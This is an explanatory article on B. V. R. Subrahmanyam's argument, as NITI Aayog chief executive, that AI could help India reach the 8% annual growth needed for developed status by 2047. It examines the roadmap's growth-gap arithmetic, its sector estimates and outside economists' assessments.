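# B. V. R. Subrahmanyam on AI and India's 2047 growth targets

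## Subrahmanyam's role, the 2047 goal and the growth it requires

B. V. R. Subrahmanyam ran NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, from February 2023 to February 2026. In September 2025 he argued that India must grow by 8% a year to become a developed country by 2047, that it cannot do so without a large rise in productivity, and that artificial intelligence "can be the decisive lever". He made the argument in a signed foreword to NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), an AI roadmap that his staff produced with the consultancy McKinsey.

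On this argument, how badly India needs AI depends on how fast its economy has to grow, and Subrahmanyam did not always give the same figure for the growth required.

### NITI Aayog and its chief executive

The Indian cabinet created NITI Aayog (the National Institution for Transforming India) on 1 January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which dated from 1950. Under the Cabinet Secretariat's *Resolution* (2015), it gives the central government and the states "strategic and technical advice". The Prime Minister chairs it, and the states' chief ministers sit on its governing council. Its thirteen objectives include designing long-term policy and monitoring government programmes, but none of them allows it to pass laws, regulate industries or distribute money. Ministries and states can also use it as an in-house consultancy on request, according to the Indian Economic Service's *NITI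 Aayog (National Institution for Transforming India)*.

The Prime Minister appoints the chief executive for a fixed term, with the rank of Secretary to the Government of India, the top grade of the civil service. In NITI Aayog's organisation chart (2025), the post is below the vice chairperson and full-time members and above the programme directors who handle subjects such as industry, energy and education. A chief executive can commission studies, bring ministries together and argue in public, but cannot give a ministry orders. When Subrahmanyam named a growth rate, he was advising the government, not committing it to that rate.

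He took up the post on 25 February 2023, according to his official profile at NITI Aayog. He had joined the Indian Administrative Service, the country's senior civil service, in 1987, and had served as Secretary in the Ministry of Commerce and Industry and as chief secretary of Jammu and Kashmir. He had also worked in the Prime Minister's Office and at the World Bank. In February 2025 the government extended his contract by a year, according to NITI Aayog's *Notification* (2025). His term ended on 24 February 2026, when the government asked Nidhi Chhibber, who headed NITI Aayog's evaluation office, to cover the job alongside her own, The Free Press Journal reported in *Nidhi Chhibber Gets Additional Charge As NITI Aayog CEO* (2026). Anurag Jain, a former chief secretary of Madhya Pradesh, took over on 17 August 2026, according to NITI Aayog.

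### What India is aiming at

Viksit Bharat ("Developed India") is the goal of making India a developed country by 2047, the hundredth year of independence. Prime Minister Narendra Modi set the goal in his 2022 Independence Day speech, according to *Charting the path to a developed India*. It has no single statistical test. According to IndBiz's *India sets ambitious target to become a US$ 30 trillion economy* (2024), NITI Aayog's approach paper of July 2024 describes a country with high income per person and advanced social, cultural, technological and institutional features.

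In practice, officials have used an economy of about $30 trillion as the marker for the 2047 goal. The Tribune reported that Subrahmanyam was already using the figure in October 2023, when he told reporters that NITI Aayog was drafting a vision document for 2047. The approach paper paired the $30 trillion with an income of $18,000 per person, up from $3.36 trillion and $2,392. At a forum of corporate public-affairs executives, Subrahmanyam projected about $18,000 to $20,000 per person by 2047, according to Deccan Herald's *Size of Indian economy can easily double by 2030*.

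These figures could be in today's dollars or the dollars of 2047. Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, so it rises when a country produces more and also when prices go up. Real GDP holds prices fixed, so it tracks only the quantity produced. Growth in nominal dollars also depends on the exchange rate. It is roughly real growth plus Indian inflation, minus the rupee's yearly fall against the dollar. If output rose by 7%, prices rose by 4% and the rupee lost 2%, the economy would grow by about 9% in nominal dollars.

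The $30 trillion is nominal. *Scenarios Towards Viksit Bharat and Net Zero* (2026), NITI Aayog's set of reports on growth and emissions, plots the 2047 total as nominal GDP in its macroeconomic volume but gives growth rates in real terms. Subrahmanyam's income range seems to correspond to that total, which would make it nominal too. Dividing $30 trillion among 1.5 to 1.7 billion people gives roughly $18,000 to $20,000 each.

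Meeting the $30 trillion target may not make India a high-income country. The World Bank counts a country as high-income once its national income per person reaches about $14,000, but it adjusts that threshold for inflation. If the threshold rises by a little over 1% a year, it will reach $18,000 by 2047 and India would only just qualify. At 2% a year, it would reach about $21,600, and India could fall short.

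### Eight per cent, or seven

Subrahmanyam argued for 8% growth most bluntly in early August 2025, at a meeting of statistical advisers from government ministries. "If you grow at 6.5%, you will not be Viksit Bharat," he told them, but at 8% India would be. He added that the gap of 1.5 percentage points looked "very minuscule" but would be immense by 2047. Scroll.in reported the remarks in *6.5% GDP growth not enough to become 'Viksit Bharat'*, citing The Indian Express. The 6.5% figure was the official estimate of India's real growth in 2024–25.

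His point about small differences is sound, because growth compounds. Over the 22 years from 2025 to 2047, an economy growing at 6.5% a year becomes about 4.0 times as large (1.065²²). At 8% it becomes about 5.4 times as large, which is 36% larger than at 6.5%. The table applies four growth rates to India's 2025 GDP of $4.18 trillion. Its last column shows how much Indian prices, converted into dollars, would also have to rise each year for GDP to reach $30 trillion.

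| Real growth a year | Size in 2047 (2025 = 1) | GDP in 2025 dollars | Further yearly price rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 4.0 | $16.7 trillion | 2.7% |
| 7% | 4.4 | $18.5 trillion | 2.2% |
| 7.5% | 4.9 | $20.5 trillion | 1.7% |
| 8% | 5.4 | $22.7 trillion | 1.3% |

If Indian prices in dollars rose by 2% a year, the Federal Reserve's target for US inflation, real growth of a little over 7% would be enough to reach $30 trillion. Growth of 8% would produce an economy of about $35 trillion, so the headline target does not by itself require 8%.

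Six months after the August talk, Subrahmanyam himself gave a lower growth figure. Launching the net-zero reports on 9 February 2026, he called the 2047 goal "doable, within reach but not easy" and said it would take growth of 7 to 7.5% for 25 years, which no more than a dozen nations had managed. Lokmat Times' *Viksit Bharat, net zero goals are compatible, says NITI Aayog CEO* (2026) reports the speech.

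The number of years may explain part of the difference. Growth of 7% for 25 years multiplies an economy by 5.4, as does 8% for 22 years. But 25 years from February 2026 ends in 2051, so this explanation works only if he was counting from 2022, the year of Modi's speech.

The occasion probably mattered more. The reports he was launching project real growth of 7.4% a year for 2026–30 and about 7% from 2030 to 2045, and he seems to have been rounding those figures. Elsewhere in the same volume, NITI Aayog puts the requirement at 7 to 8% in real rupee terms, which covers both of his figures. His 8% also matches the government's annual Economic Survey, which calls for around 8% at constant prices "for about a decade or two", according to Outlook Business' *'Savings Rate Needs to be Much Higher for 8% Growth'*. Growth of 8% for a decade or two, followed by a slower stretch, could average close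 to 7.5%.

He gave no such explanation in the remarks that the press reported, and he did not separate real from nominal growth. In the February speech he also expected the economy to grow "seven to eight times by 2047". Real growth of 7.5% a year would multiply it only 6.1 times even over 25 years, so he was apparently pairing a real growth rate with a nominal multiple. It is also unclear whether 7% would have met the test he set in August. Over 22 years, 7% growth would leave the economy nearly a fifth smaller than 8% would. The required rate matters for his argument about AI because the AI roadmap uses 8% to calculate the shortfall that AI is supposed to help close, and a lower requirement would shrink that shortfall.

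Other economists in and around the government have given both lower and higher figures than Subrahmanyam. Arvind Virmani, a full-time member of NITI Aayog, said in March 2025 that average real growth of 6 to 6.2% would be enough, according to Scroll.in. He is also listed as chairperson in the 2026 volume that gives the 7 to 8% requirement. S. Mahendra Dev, who chairs the Prime Minister's economic advisory council, has said 7 to 8%, in The Tribune's *India needs 7-8% growth for Viksit Bharat*. K. P. Krishnan, a fellow at Ashoka University's policy centre, used the World Bank's high-income threshold. In *India's 2047 ambitions need large foreign capital inflows, deep reforms* (2026), he calculated that raising income per person from $2,700 to $14,000 in 20 years takes growth of 8.5% a year. That is growth per person, so with a rising population the whole economy would have to grow faster.

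Much of this disagreement is about what "developed" means. *Amrit Kaal of the India*, an essay on the website of the Embassy of India, Thimphu, estimates that real growth of 6.5% would raise income per person to about $10,000 by 2047. That is far above India's current level but well below even today's high-income threshold. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, warned in 2024 that 6% growth would leave India a lower-middle-income country in 2047, according to The Federal's *Is NITI Ayog overly optimistic about Viksit Bharat and Net Zero goals?*. That seems too pessimistic, since the fourfold rise in GDP he expected would put India well within the World Bank's upper-middle-income band. If "developed" means high-income, Subrahmanyam was right that 6.5% growth is too slow, unless the rupee appreciates substantially in real terms. Virmani's 6% would be enough only with such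 appreciation or a lower standard for "developed".

### Where the extra growth could come from

India has reached 8% growth in good years but has not sustained it over the past decade. Real GDP grew by 9.2% in 2023–24 and 6.5% the year after. The compound rate over the decade to 2024–25 was 6%, and the average excluding the two pandemic years was 7.1%. The official estimate for the first quarter of 2026–27 was 7.8%, on a new data series, as The Free Press Journal reported in *CEA defends India's 7.8% GDP growth*. Subrahmanyam was asking for slightly faster growth than that every year for 22 years.

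An economy can grow by putting more people to work, by giving them more equipment and infrastructure, or by getting more out of both, which economists call raising total factor productivity. The NITI Aayog modellers' path to $30 trillion uses optimistic assumptions about all three. They assume that investment stays near 34% of GDP until 2047 and that the share of women in the labour force, 35% in 2023–24, rises towards 70%. They also assume that education and health converge to developed-country levels, and that total factor productivity grows by 2.18% a year until 2035, up from about 1.88% in the 2010s.

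The modellers also calibrated this path to reach $30 trillion. It therefore shows what would have to go right for India to meet the target, but is poor evidence that India will. More important for Subrahmanyam's argument, all of those improvements together yield growth of a little over 7%, so 8% growth would require a further source.

The usual ways of raising growth each have a limit. More investment needs more saving, and Outlook Business reported Dev's argument that 8% growth would require a savings rate well above the present 30% of GDP. Moving workers out of farming would help a great deal, since agriculture employs 46% of Indian workers but produces about 15% of output, and a service worker produces three to four times as much as a farm worker. But India's service industries have had little room for surplus rural labour, and manufacturing's share of output, about 18%, is well below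 China's. Subrahmanyam argued for these approaches. In May 2025 he told an industry summit that reaching $30 trillion would take a transformation of education, energy and manufacturing, along with far more urbanisation, as Prasad (2025) reported in *Education, manufacturing key to India's growth*. Those changes take years of building and schooling.

If the workforce grew by 1% a year, 8% economic growth would require output per worker to rise by almost 7% a year. In this context, Subrahmanyam writes in his foreword that "we have no option but to significantly raise productivity across the economy". AI would appeal to a planner facing this target because it might raise output in the jobs people already hold, without first moving them to a city or a factory.

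## How AI is supposed to raise India's growth to 8%

Subrahmanyam gave two very different estimates of AI's contribution in September 2025. In his foreword to the AI roadmap, he wrote that wider use of AI across industries could supply "nearly 30-35%" of the extra growth India needs to reach 8%, and AI in research and development "at least 20-30%". Together, these would supply between half and two-thirds of the extra growth.

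At the launch on 15 September, Subrahmanyam said the use of AI alone would bring "at least 2 trillion dollars extra by 2035", according to The Tribune's *AI to create new job opportunities, add USD 2 trillion extra*. He said it would make India "the fastest by a mile" among growing economies.

Subrahmanyam spoke similarly about new technology in general. He said India could not become a developed nation without investing in it, according to IANS's *AI could add $1.9 trillion to Indian economy by 2035*. Outlook Business' *NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub Rolls Out Roadmap for Leadership* reports that he said incremental change would not be enough when discussing a plan for advanced manufacturing.

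Most of the sums behind the foreword are simple enough to rebuild. The $2 trillion is harder to trace.

### The growth gap

The Frontier Tech Hub, the NITI Aayog unit that produced the AI roadmap, relied heavily on McKinsey. Two McKinsey partners sat on the project's expert council, and the Hub took its adoption forecasts, most of its list of growth industries and its estimate of AI's worldwide value from the firm's models and reports. Subrahmanyam's percentages therefore largely reflect McKinsey's view of AI, applied to India, and are not independent support for it.

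The calculation starts from an Indian GDP of $3.6 trillion in 2024. NITI Aayog takes 5.7% as the current growth rate, which over eleven years gives a baseline GDP of $6.6 trillion in 2035. Growth of 8% would give $8.4 trillion, though the roadmap gives $8.3 trillion, which corresponds to 7.9%. The growth gap of $1.7 trillion is the difference between $8.3 trillion and the baseline. Both rates appear to be adjusted for inflation, since the modellers measure productivity from real GDP, so the totals are roughly in 2024 dollars.

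NITI Aayog names three levers, its word for the routes by which AI could close part of this gap.

| Lever | Share of the growth gap | Extra GDP in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider adoption of AI across industries | 30–35% | $500–600 billion |
| AI in research and development | 20–30% | $280–475 billion |
| Innovation in technology services | 15–20% | $255–340 billion |

The dollar figure for technology services is the percentage multiplied by the $1.7 trillion gap, because the roadmap leaves that lever to a separate report. The two columns do not quite match for research and development, where $280–475 billion is 16 to 28% of the gap.

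### Putting AI to work in existing industries

The adoption lever is the largest and has the most detailed model. McKinsey's model divides the work of about 850 occupations in 16 sectors into some 2,100 activities. For each activity, it estimates when technology could match the top quarter of human workers, how long a usable product would take to build, and whether using it would be worth the cost at Indian wages. From these estimates, it calculates the share of each sector's work that AI could take over by 2035. "AI" here includes data analytics and robots as well as machine learning.

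The modellers then use that share to estimate growth. Take a sector with 100 workers who each produce $5,000 a year, or $500,000 in all, and suppose that AI takes over the work of 20 of them. NITI Aayog assumes that those 20 find other work in the same sector, with about the same output per worker. The remaining 80 still produce $400,000, AI produces the $100,000 that the 20 used to produce, and the 20 produce another $100,000 in their new jobs, so output rises by 20% to $600,000. The modellers convert the gain into a faster annual growth rate for each sector and apply that rate to its 2024 GDP.

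All of the growth in this example comes from the redeployment assumption. If the 20 workers find no other work, output stays at $500,000, although productivity rises by 25% because 80 people now produce what 100 did. If ten of the 20 find work, output rises by 10%. Across the economy, redeploying only half the displaced workers would cut the adoption lever's contribution to $250–300 billion. The roadmap allows for redeployment at up to 20% lower productivity, but its listed assumptions do not include lasting unemployment.

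The condition that everyone finds equally productive work in the same sector is hard to meet. The sector has to sell the additional output and provide the redeployed workers with equipment and premises as good as those they had before, since equipment and premises affect output per worker. NITI Aayog acknowledges the demand problem in its chapter on manufacturing, warning that productivity gains "alone will not deliver impact" without matching industrial and trade policy.

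The model could also be wrong in the other direction, because the redeployment calculation leaves out two effects. AI that performs like the best quarter of workers would produce more than the average worker it replaced, and some displaced workers would move to better jobs in other sectors.

The gain also depends on how quickly India adopts AI. The modellers tried early, middle and late adoption dates for each sector, and their $500–600 billion estimate assumes accelerated adoption. They describe India's adoption so far as slow.

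### New industries and technology services

For research and development, the modellers worked from the revenue of whole industries. They chose 18 that they expect to grow fast, 11 from a global McKinsey list and 7 for their relevance to India. Their combined revenue was $640–750 billion in 2023, and NITI Aayog projects it will reach $3.6–4.5 trillion in 2035, which is growth of roughly 16% a year.

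Revenue overstates an industry's contribution to GDP because it includes the cost of what the industry buys from other firms, so the modellers scaled the increase down to $1.4–1.9 trillion of GDP. They judged AI to be the main source of growth in ten of the 18 industries, including semiconductors, medical devices and cloud services. Those ten account for $380–660 billion of the increase, of which the modellers attribute $280–475 billion to AI. They treat this as a minimum because AI may open up industries that nobody has yet listed.

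The last step attributes nearly three-quarters of the ten industries' growth to AI, and the description of the method gives no reason for that share. A bigger problem is that the calculation counts growth since 2023, but the growth gap is the amount by which GDP in 2035 has to exceed the baseline, which already includes any growth these industries would have had anyway.

If the ten industries grow as fast as the 18 combined, and would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the baseline economy, about a fifth of their growth would be counted twice. The overlap could be larger, because some of them, including cloud services, would probably have outgrown the economy anyway. But the modellers cut their estimate from $380–660 billion to $280–475 billion, possibly to remove some or all of this overlap.

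In February 2026, NITI Aayog published *India's Technology Services* (2026), with a foreword that Subrahmanyam signed in his last weeks in office. The technology services industry has annual revenue of about $265 billion. The Frontier Tech Hub wants that to reach $750–850 billion by 2035 but expects $500–580 billion on the present course, a shortfall of $250–300 billion. That shortfall is 15–18% of the growth gap, so it may well be the same estimate as the AI roadmap's 15–20%. If it is, the roadmap treats revenue as GDP and assumes that AI will close the entire shortfall, which the Hub measured from a target.

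The target also seems to be based on a larger GDP. The Hub describes $750–850 billion as 7 to 8% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $10.6 trillion in 2035. Inflation may explain why this is higher than $8.3 trillion, if the services report uses 2035 prices. If both reports use the same year's prices, 7 to 8% of $8.3 trillion would be $580–660 billion, only about $80 billion more than the Hub already expects.

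The report also lists AI-led automation among the causes of the industry's slowdown to 4–5% annual growth. Subrahmanyam wrote in the foreword that automation was challenging a business model that relied on scale and low cost. A full estimate of AI's effect would subtract the revenue Indian firms lose to AI from the revenue they gain from it.

### The total, and the $2 trillion

The three levers sum to 65–85% of the growth gap, or $1.1–1.4 trillion. Business Today's *Niti Aayog maps India's AI moment* (2025) gives the same range as NITI Aayog's own estimate. Adding this amount to the baseline brings GDP in 2035 to $7.7–8.0 trillion, which requires growth of about 7.2–7.6% a year. Even if every lever works as planned, reaching 8% requires another 0.4–0.8 percentage points from sources other than AI. If only half the displaced workers find new jobs, the levers' total falls to roughly $0.85–1.15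 trillion and growth to 6.8–7.2%.

Subrahmanyam's $2 trillion figure is larger than both the levers' total and the growth gap. Adding it to the baseline would bring growth to 8.2%. He described it as two-thirds of the economy, but it is 56% of the roadmap's GDP figure for 2024 and a little under half of GDP for 2025.

He gave no source for the figure in his reported remarks. He may have rounded up the $1.7 trillion gap, or he may have been thinking of the $1.9 trillion at the top of the range for all 18 growth industries. IANS also presented the $1.9 trillion as AI's contribution, although AI is the main driver in only ten of those industries.

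Another possibility is the roadmap's global estimate. It cites McKinsey for the claim that AI adoption will add $17–26 trillion to the world economy over a decade, and suggests that India could capture 10 to 15% of this. *AI Adoption Can Bridge $1.4 Tn Growth Gap* (Gupta, 2025) puts India's gain at $2–3 trillion, though the full range is $1.7–3.9 trillion. This is the most optimistic estimate in the roadmap. India produces about 4% of world output, so its share of the gains would have to be about two and a half to four times its share of output. India would need a similarly disproportionate gain to grow "fastest by a mile", since its competitors are adopting AI too.

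### A low baseline

The growth gap is this large partly because the baseline is low. Xinhua's *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27* (2026) reports an official growth estimate of 7.9% for July to September 2026. The rating agency ICRA forecast 7.1% for the whole of 2026–27 in its *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Even in 2024–25, a weaker year, growth was 6.5%. The table applies these rates to the roadmap's $3.6 trillion and measures the gap from the $8.4 trillion that 8% growth actually gives.

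| Annual growth without extra AI | GDP in 2035 | Gap to $8.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (the roadmap's baseline) | $6.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 6.5% | $7.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 7.1% | $7.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 7.9% | $8.3 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

With a 6.5% baseline, the three levers, taken at face value, would lift growth to between 7.9% and 8.3%, so AI alone could be enough to reach 8%. A higher baseline makes Subrahmanyam's target easier to reach but leaves less for AI to contribute, and with a baseline of 7.9% India would hardly need the levers.

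However, a few strong quarters don't reliably predict growth over a decade. India grew 6% a year over the decade to 2024–25, which is not far above the roadmap's figure. The new data series also makes recent growth look stronger. ICRA notes that it raised estimated growth for 2025–26 while lowering the estimated size of the economy. A baseline of 6 to 6.5% would be easier to defend than either 5.7% or 7.9%, and it would put the gap at about $1.2–1.6 trillion.

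### How outside economists see it

Tom Orlik, chief economist of Bloomberg Economics, estimated in an October 2026 interview with Business Standard that AI could add as much as 0.9 percentage points to India's annual growth (*AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India*, 2026). Like McKinsey, his team assesses tasks as well as occupations. This upper limit depends on AI making people more productive in their existing jobs.

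NITI Aayog's three levers together would add 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points to growth, about twice Orlik's maximum. The adoption lever alone would add 0.7 to 0.8 points, within his limit. His estimate therefore gives some support to the adoption lever but allows for little additional growth from the other two, where the roadmap's method is weaker.

Orlik expects productivity gains to take three to five years, because firms first have to build AI into their business processes. An extra 0.9 points from 2024 onwards would add about $650 billion to the baseline by 2035, or 38% of the growth gap. If the boost began only between 2029 and 2031, it would add $230–350 billion.

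He was more guarded about AI that replaces workers, which might raise productivity while eliminating jobs, with the gains going mainly to business owners and early investors. He put no growth figure on that outcome, which the redeployment assumption rules out.

Krishnamurthy Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the government, is far more optimistic about growth. He expects India to sustain 8% growth until 2047 with help from AI and other new industries, Outlook Business reported. But he considers investment central. India grew faster than 8% when private investment exceeded 30% of GDP, he said in Business Today's *Need judicial, bureaucratic reforms* (2026), and the figure is now 22–23%. AI could make that shortfall harder to fix for a while because, as Orlik observed, the American boom in AI data centres is drawing capital from the rest of the world.

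### After 2035

The AI roadmap's growth figures stop in 2035, twelve years before the 2047 target. Adopting AI raises the level of output, but once most firms have adopted it, growth falls back unless the technology keeps improving or spreads to new kinds of work. If India's GDP reached $8.3 trillion in 2035 and growth then returned to 5.7%, GDP in 2047 would be about $16 trillion in 2024 dollars, compared with about $21 trillion at 8% growth.

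In April 2026, after Subrahmanyam had left, NITI Aayog published a plan that runs to 2047. It sets out a route to a $30 trillion economy that combines AI with data and shared digital systems, according to DT Next (2026). The Frontier Tech Hub's manufacturing roadmap warns that India could lose $1 trillion of additional manufacturing GDP by 2047 if it fails to adopt AI and other frontier technologies, Outlook Business reported. Even if AI accounted for all of that $1 trillion, it would cover only about a fifth of the difference between $16 trillion and $21 trillion.

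## The industries named and the gains expected in each

Subrahmanyam named four industries in his foreword to the AI roadmap. He wrote that banking and manufacturing "can deploy AI today" and that drug discovery and software-defined vehicles would help build "the next engines of growth". The table compares his staff's 2035 projection for each industry with the $1.7 trillion growth gap.

| Industry | What AI would do | Gain in 2035 | Share of growth gap |
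|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | Cheaper lending, compliance and customer service | $50–55 billion | 3% |
| Manufacturing | Fewer breakdowns and defects, better design | $85–100 billion | 5–6% |
| Pharmaceuticals | Faster, cheaper discovery of new drugs | $5–8 billion | Under 0.5% |
| Vehicles and components | Paid software features, faster design of parts | $5.5–8 billion | Under 0.5% |

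The gains expected in the four industries total about $145–170 billion, at most a tenth of the gap. Subrahmanyam expected the two levers these industries illustrate to supply half to two-thirds of the gap, so most of his estimate depends on industries he did not name.

### Banking and manufacturing

Checking a small borrower can cost a bank almost as much as checking a large one, so many small loans are not worth making. NITI Aayog expects AI to lower that cost by assessing applicants' cash flow, utility payments and tax filings as well as their credit history. Sanjay Malhotra, governor of India's central bank, also argued in *Winning in the AI Era* (2026) that such models could help banks lend to gig workers and small firms without formal accounts. AI would also check for fraud, prepare regulatory returns and answer routine requests in several languages.

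Much has to change in banking first. Most banks run on old core systems, and connecting AI to them can take years. Many Indians have left too little digital data for a model to assess them. Small banks cannot afford the computing power, so NITI Aayog suggests shared processors that they could rent by use. Malhotra wants every bank to list all the AI systems it runs and to be able to explain any decision that materially affects a customer.

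Banks' past spending on technology is a reason for caution about the gains expected from AI. According to BCG's *Winning in the AI Era* (2026), a consultancy report for the same banking conference, Indian banks' productivity improved little over the past decade, though it has picked up in the last two or three years. Some of the recent improvement comes from smaller workforces. Axis Bank's and HDFC Bank's workforces each shrank by more than 3,000 in 2025–26, mainly because of long-term investment in technology, according to Rediff's *Automation nudges banks towards leaner workforce* (2026). Such savings add to GDP only if the workers find other productive jobs, as is true of the adoption lever as a whole.

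In factories, AI can use sensor readings to predict when a machine will fail, so engineers can repair it before production stops. It can also spot defects as they occur and help design products that are cheaper to make. These uses need computers close to the machines, fast and reliable networks, and production data that manufacturers and their suppliers are willing to share, and small firms often have none of these.

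Under its adoption lever, the AI roadmap examines only financial services and manufacturing in detail. These two industries would contribute about a quarter of the $500–600 billion expected from that lever, and the remaining 14 sectors would contribute the other $365–445 billion. NITI Aayog suggests extending the analysis to construction, trade and professional services, but does not explain how AI would raise output there.

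The roadmap also claims that AI could account for "up to 20-25%" of output in both sectors by 2035, but its own dollar figures suggest a much smaller share. NITI Aayog's *Reimagining Manufacturing*, a separate plan from October 2025, projects manufacturing output of $1.05 trillion in 2035 if past trends continue. If AI added the roadmap's $85–100 billion to that, it would account for about 8% of manufacturing output. For a 20–25% share, AI would have to add $260–350 billion.

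A gain of $50–55 billion would be 20–25% of financial services output only if the sector produced $200–275 billion, or 3–4% of baseline GDP. The sector is probably at least twice that size. NITI Aayog puts its four detailed industries at roughly 25% of GDP in 2035, and manufacturing, which includes drugs and vehicles, accounts for about 16 points of that, leaving about 9 for financial services. The 20–25% figure may be a mistake, since financial services and manufacturing together account for about a quarter of the gains from the adoption lever.

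Researchers have so far measured smaller gains than the lever requires. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in companies, includes a study that matched the European Investment Bank's investment survey to company accounts for EU and US firms from 2019 to 2024. Adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4%, mostly in large firms. The gain came through capital deepening, meaning that firms invested in more equipment and software per worker.

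The adoption lever would make India's economy 8–9% larger than the baseline. If every Indian firm gained 4%, the increase would be about $265 billion, roughly half the projection. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so 4% is probably too low for 2035. The concentration of gains in large firms is a more lasting concern, because most people in India work in small businesses or for themselves.

### New drugs and software-assisted vehicles

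Generics, copies of drugs whose patents have expired, make up 80% of India's pharmaceutical market. Developing a new drug costs $1–2 billion and takes more than ten years, which has kept most Indian firms from doing it. AI can propose new molecules and predict how they will behave before a laboratory makes them. Drawing on McKinsey's work, NITI Aayog expects AI to cut research and development costs by 20–30%, shorten discovery by 60–80% and raise the success rate of clinical trials by 5–15%. It cites a Boston company that took a lung drug from concept to first-phase trials in under 30 months.

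NITI Aayog projects that India could license or launch 90–110 new drugs by 2034, worth $5–8 billion. If that is the total, each drug would bring in only $55–75 million on average, far less than the cost of developing it even after a 30% saving. The projection makes more sense if Indian firms sell most of their drugs early. The plan allows a firm to license a drug after discovery, or after the first or second phase of trials, instead of taking it to market. Selling early avoids the most expensive trials but leaves most of the eventual profit to the buyer.

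To reach that goal, the roadmap calls for a database of 10 million genomes, 100,000 scientists trained in computational biology and AI, and far more computing power. It also wants regulators to approve drugs in 15 months instead of 20–25. Patents are another obstacle, because some countries may refuse to protect a molecule if AI did most of the inventing.

By 2035, 18–20 million vehicles in a market of 40–45 million are expected to be "software-assisted", meaning that software controls many of their functions and manufacturers can update it remotely. Of these, 13–15 million would be two-wheelers and only 4–5 million would be passenger vehicles. NITI Aayog expects India to reach "Level 3" automation by 2035, where a vehicle can drive itself in certain conditions. Subscriptions to software features would bring in a total of $6–8 billion by then, including $1.5–2 billion in 2035.

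A larger gain would come from designing components. Engineers test a part by simulating heat, stress and airflow, which can take hours or days for each version. A neural network trained on earlier simulations can estimate the result in milliseconds, so engineers can try many more designs. NITI Aayog values the resulting exports and import substitution at $20–25 billion in one passage of the chapter and $25–30 billion in another. The second figure is cumulative to 2035, and the first appears to be too. The gain in 2035 alone would be $4–6 billion, a substantial amount for an industry that now exports $7–8 billion of parts a year.

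India would need 10,000 km of roads with fast wireless links, six to eight test parks, more than 30,000 specialist engineers, two chip factories, and three shared simulation laboratories for smaller suppliers. It would also have to match international rules on vehicle cybersecurity by 2028 or risk losing access to European and Japanese buyers.

Even if the $5–8 billion for drugs is an annual figure, drugs and vehicles together would account for less than 4% of the $280–475 billion that the roadmap expects from AI in research and development. These two industries are examples of how AI might create new products, but they are weak evidence for an estimate that large.

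### The later plans for factories and technology services

In his foreword to *Reimagining Manufacturing*, which the Frontier Tech Hub produced with Deloitte and the Confederation of Indian Industry, Subrahmanyam called for advanced manufacturing to become a national priority. In the plan, NITI Aayog warns of $270 billion in lost manufacturing GDP by 2035 and $1 trillion by 2047. It bases both figures on four frontier technologies: AI, robotics, advanced materials and digital twins, which are virtual copies of machines or plants that engineers use to test changes. The losses are growth that India would miss, not a fall from today's output.

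The AI roadmap's $85–100 billion for manufacturing already includes robots, but it is only about a third of the $270 billion. Advanced materials and digital twins would therefore have to supply most of the other $170–185 billion, unless Deloitte's method produces higher estimates than McKinsey's. The technologies also would not be enough to meet the government's aim of raising manufacturing to 25% of GDP. The plan projects that manufacturing will fall $5.1 trillion short of its 2047 target at current growth, and the $1 trillion would close only a fifth of that gap.

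Many of the plan's proposals are for small suppliers. AI design assistants would help them develop parts in days instead of months, and twenty industrial parks would give them access to laboratories and equipment they could not afford alone. Large manufacturers would help their suppliers adopt the same tools.

Subrahmanyam also wrote a foreword to the technology services roadmap of February 2026. The roadmap's target of $750–850 billion in annual revenue by 2035 would require growth of 10–11% a year, but NITI Aayog expects 5–7%.

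That lower forecast already includes $100–120 billion from new lines of business, most of them related to AI. Services built around AI agents would bring in $40–50 billion, software products $20–25 billion, data centres and data services $10–15 billion, and research and engineering for foreign companies $25–35 billion. Even if all of these succeed, the shortfall would still be $250–300 billion. NITI Aayog recommends faster approvals, more research and retraining to close it, but doesn't identify any other business that would supply the revenue.

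The roadmap advises firms to aim for efficiency gains of 70% or more, but measured gains are more modest. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 200 million records of work at firms that adopted the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor. It found moderate gains in coding activity and completed tasks, with no loss of quality. Its data end in 2025, so they do not cover the more capable coding agents that firms have adopted since. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the wider research on such assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, which makes the studies hard to compare. It concluded that the tools can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple general estimate.

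The best recent Indian evidence comes from *AI and Jobs*, a survey of 651 IT firms in ten cities that ICRIER, an economic research institute, carried out with OpenAI between November 2025 and January 2026. It covered more than 1,900 business divisions that AI had affected most. Divisions producing more with the same number of staff or fewer outnumbered those with falling productivity by 3.5 to 1, according to IANS's *India's IT sector successfully navigates GenAI transition*. DQ Channels reported that nearly a third had both higher output and lower costs, but that only 4% of firms had trained more than half their staff in AI.

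This supports the claim that AI is already making Indian technology firms more productive, and the low level of training suggests that further gains are possible. But the 3.5-to-1 ratio counts divisions and does not measure how much each one gained. The firms also assessed themselves, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. Higher output may not raise revenue, because clients can demand lower prices for work that AI has made cheaper.

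### Informal workers and farmers

About 490 million Indians, roughly 90% of the labour force, work without written contracts, job security or social protection. NITI Aayog's *AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (October 2025) proposes a national mission to bring AI and other technologies to these workers. Subrahmanyam signed a foreword and said at the launch that "collaboration is not optional — it is non-negotiable" (IANS, *NITI Aayog unveils roadmap on AI to empower 490 million informal workers*). He called for research to make the technology cheaper and for large-scale retraining.

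Spoken interfaces in local languages would let workers who cannot read use digital services. Digital contracts would release payment once someone verified the work, and short courses would give workers credentials to show employers. Small robots could sow and weed. The mission would aim to raise informal workers' average annual income from $1,800 to $5,500 by 2035 and $14,500 by 2047, compared with about $6,000 in 2047 on current growth. Output per hour would rise from $5 to $49.

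NITI Aayog sets these figures as targets, not as estimates of what AI would add. Meeting them would require income to grow about 10% a year for 22 years, faster than the 8% Subrahmanyam gives for the whole economy. The income and hourly figures also seem to use different measures, since someone producing $5 an hour would produce $1,800 in only 360 hours. The plan assumes that hardware costs will fall by about 80% in five years and that every worker will have reliable internet access and a suitable device.

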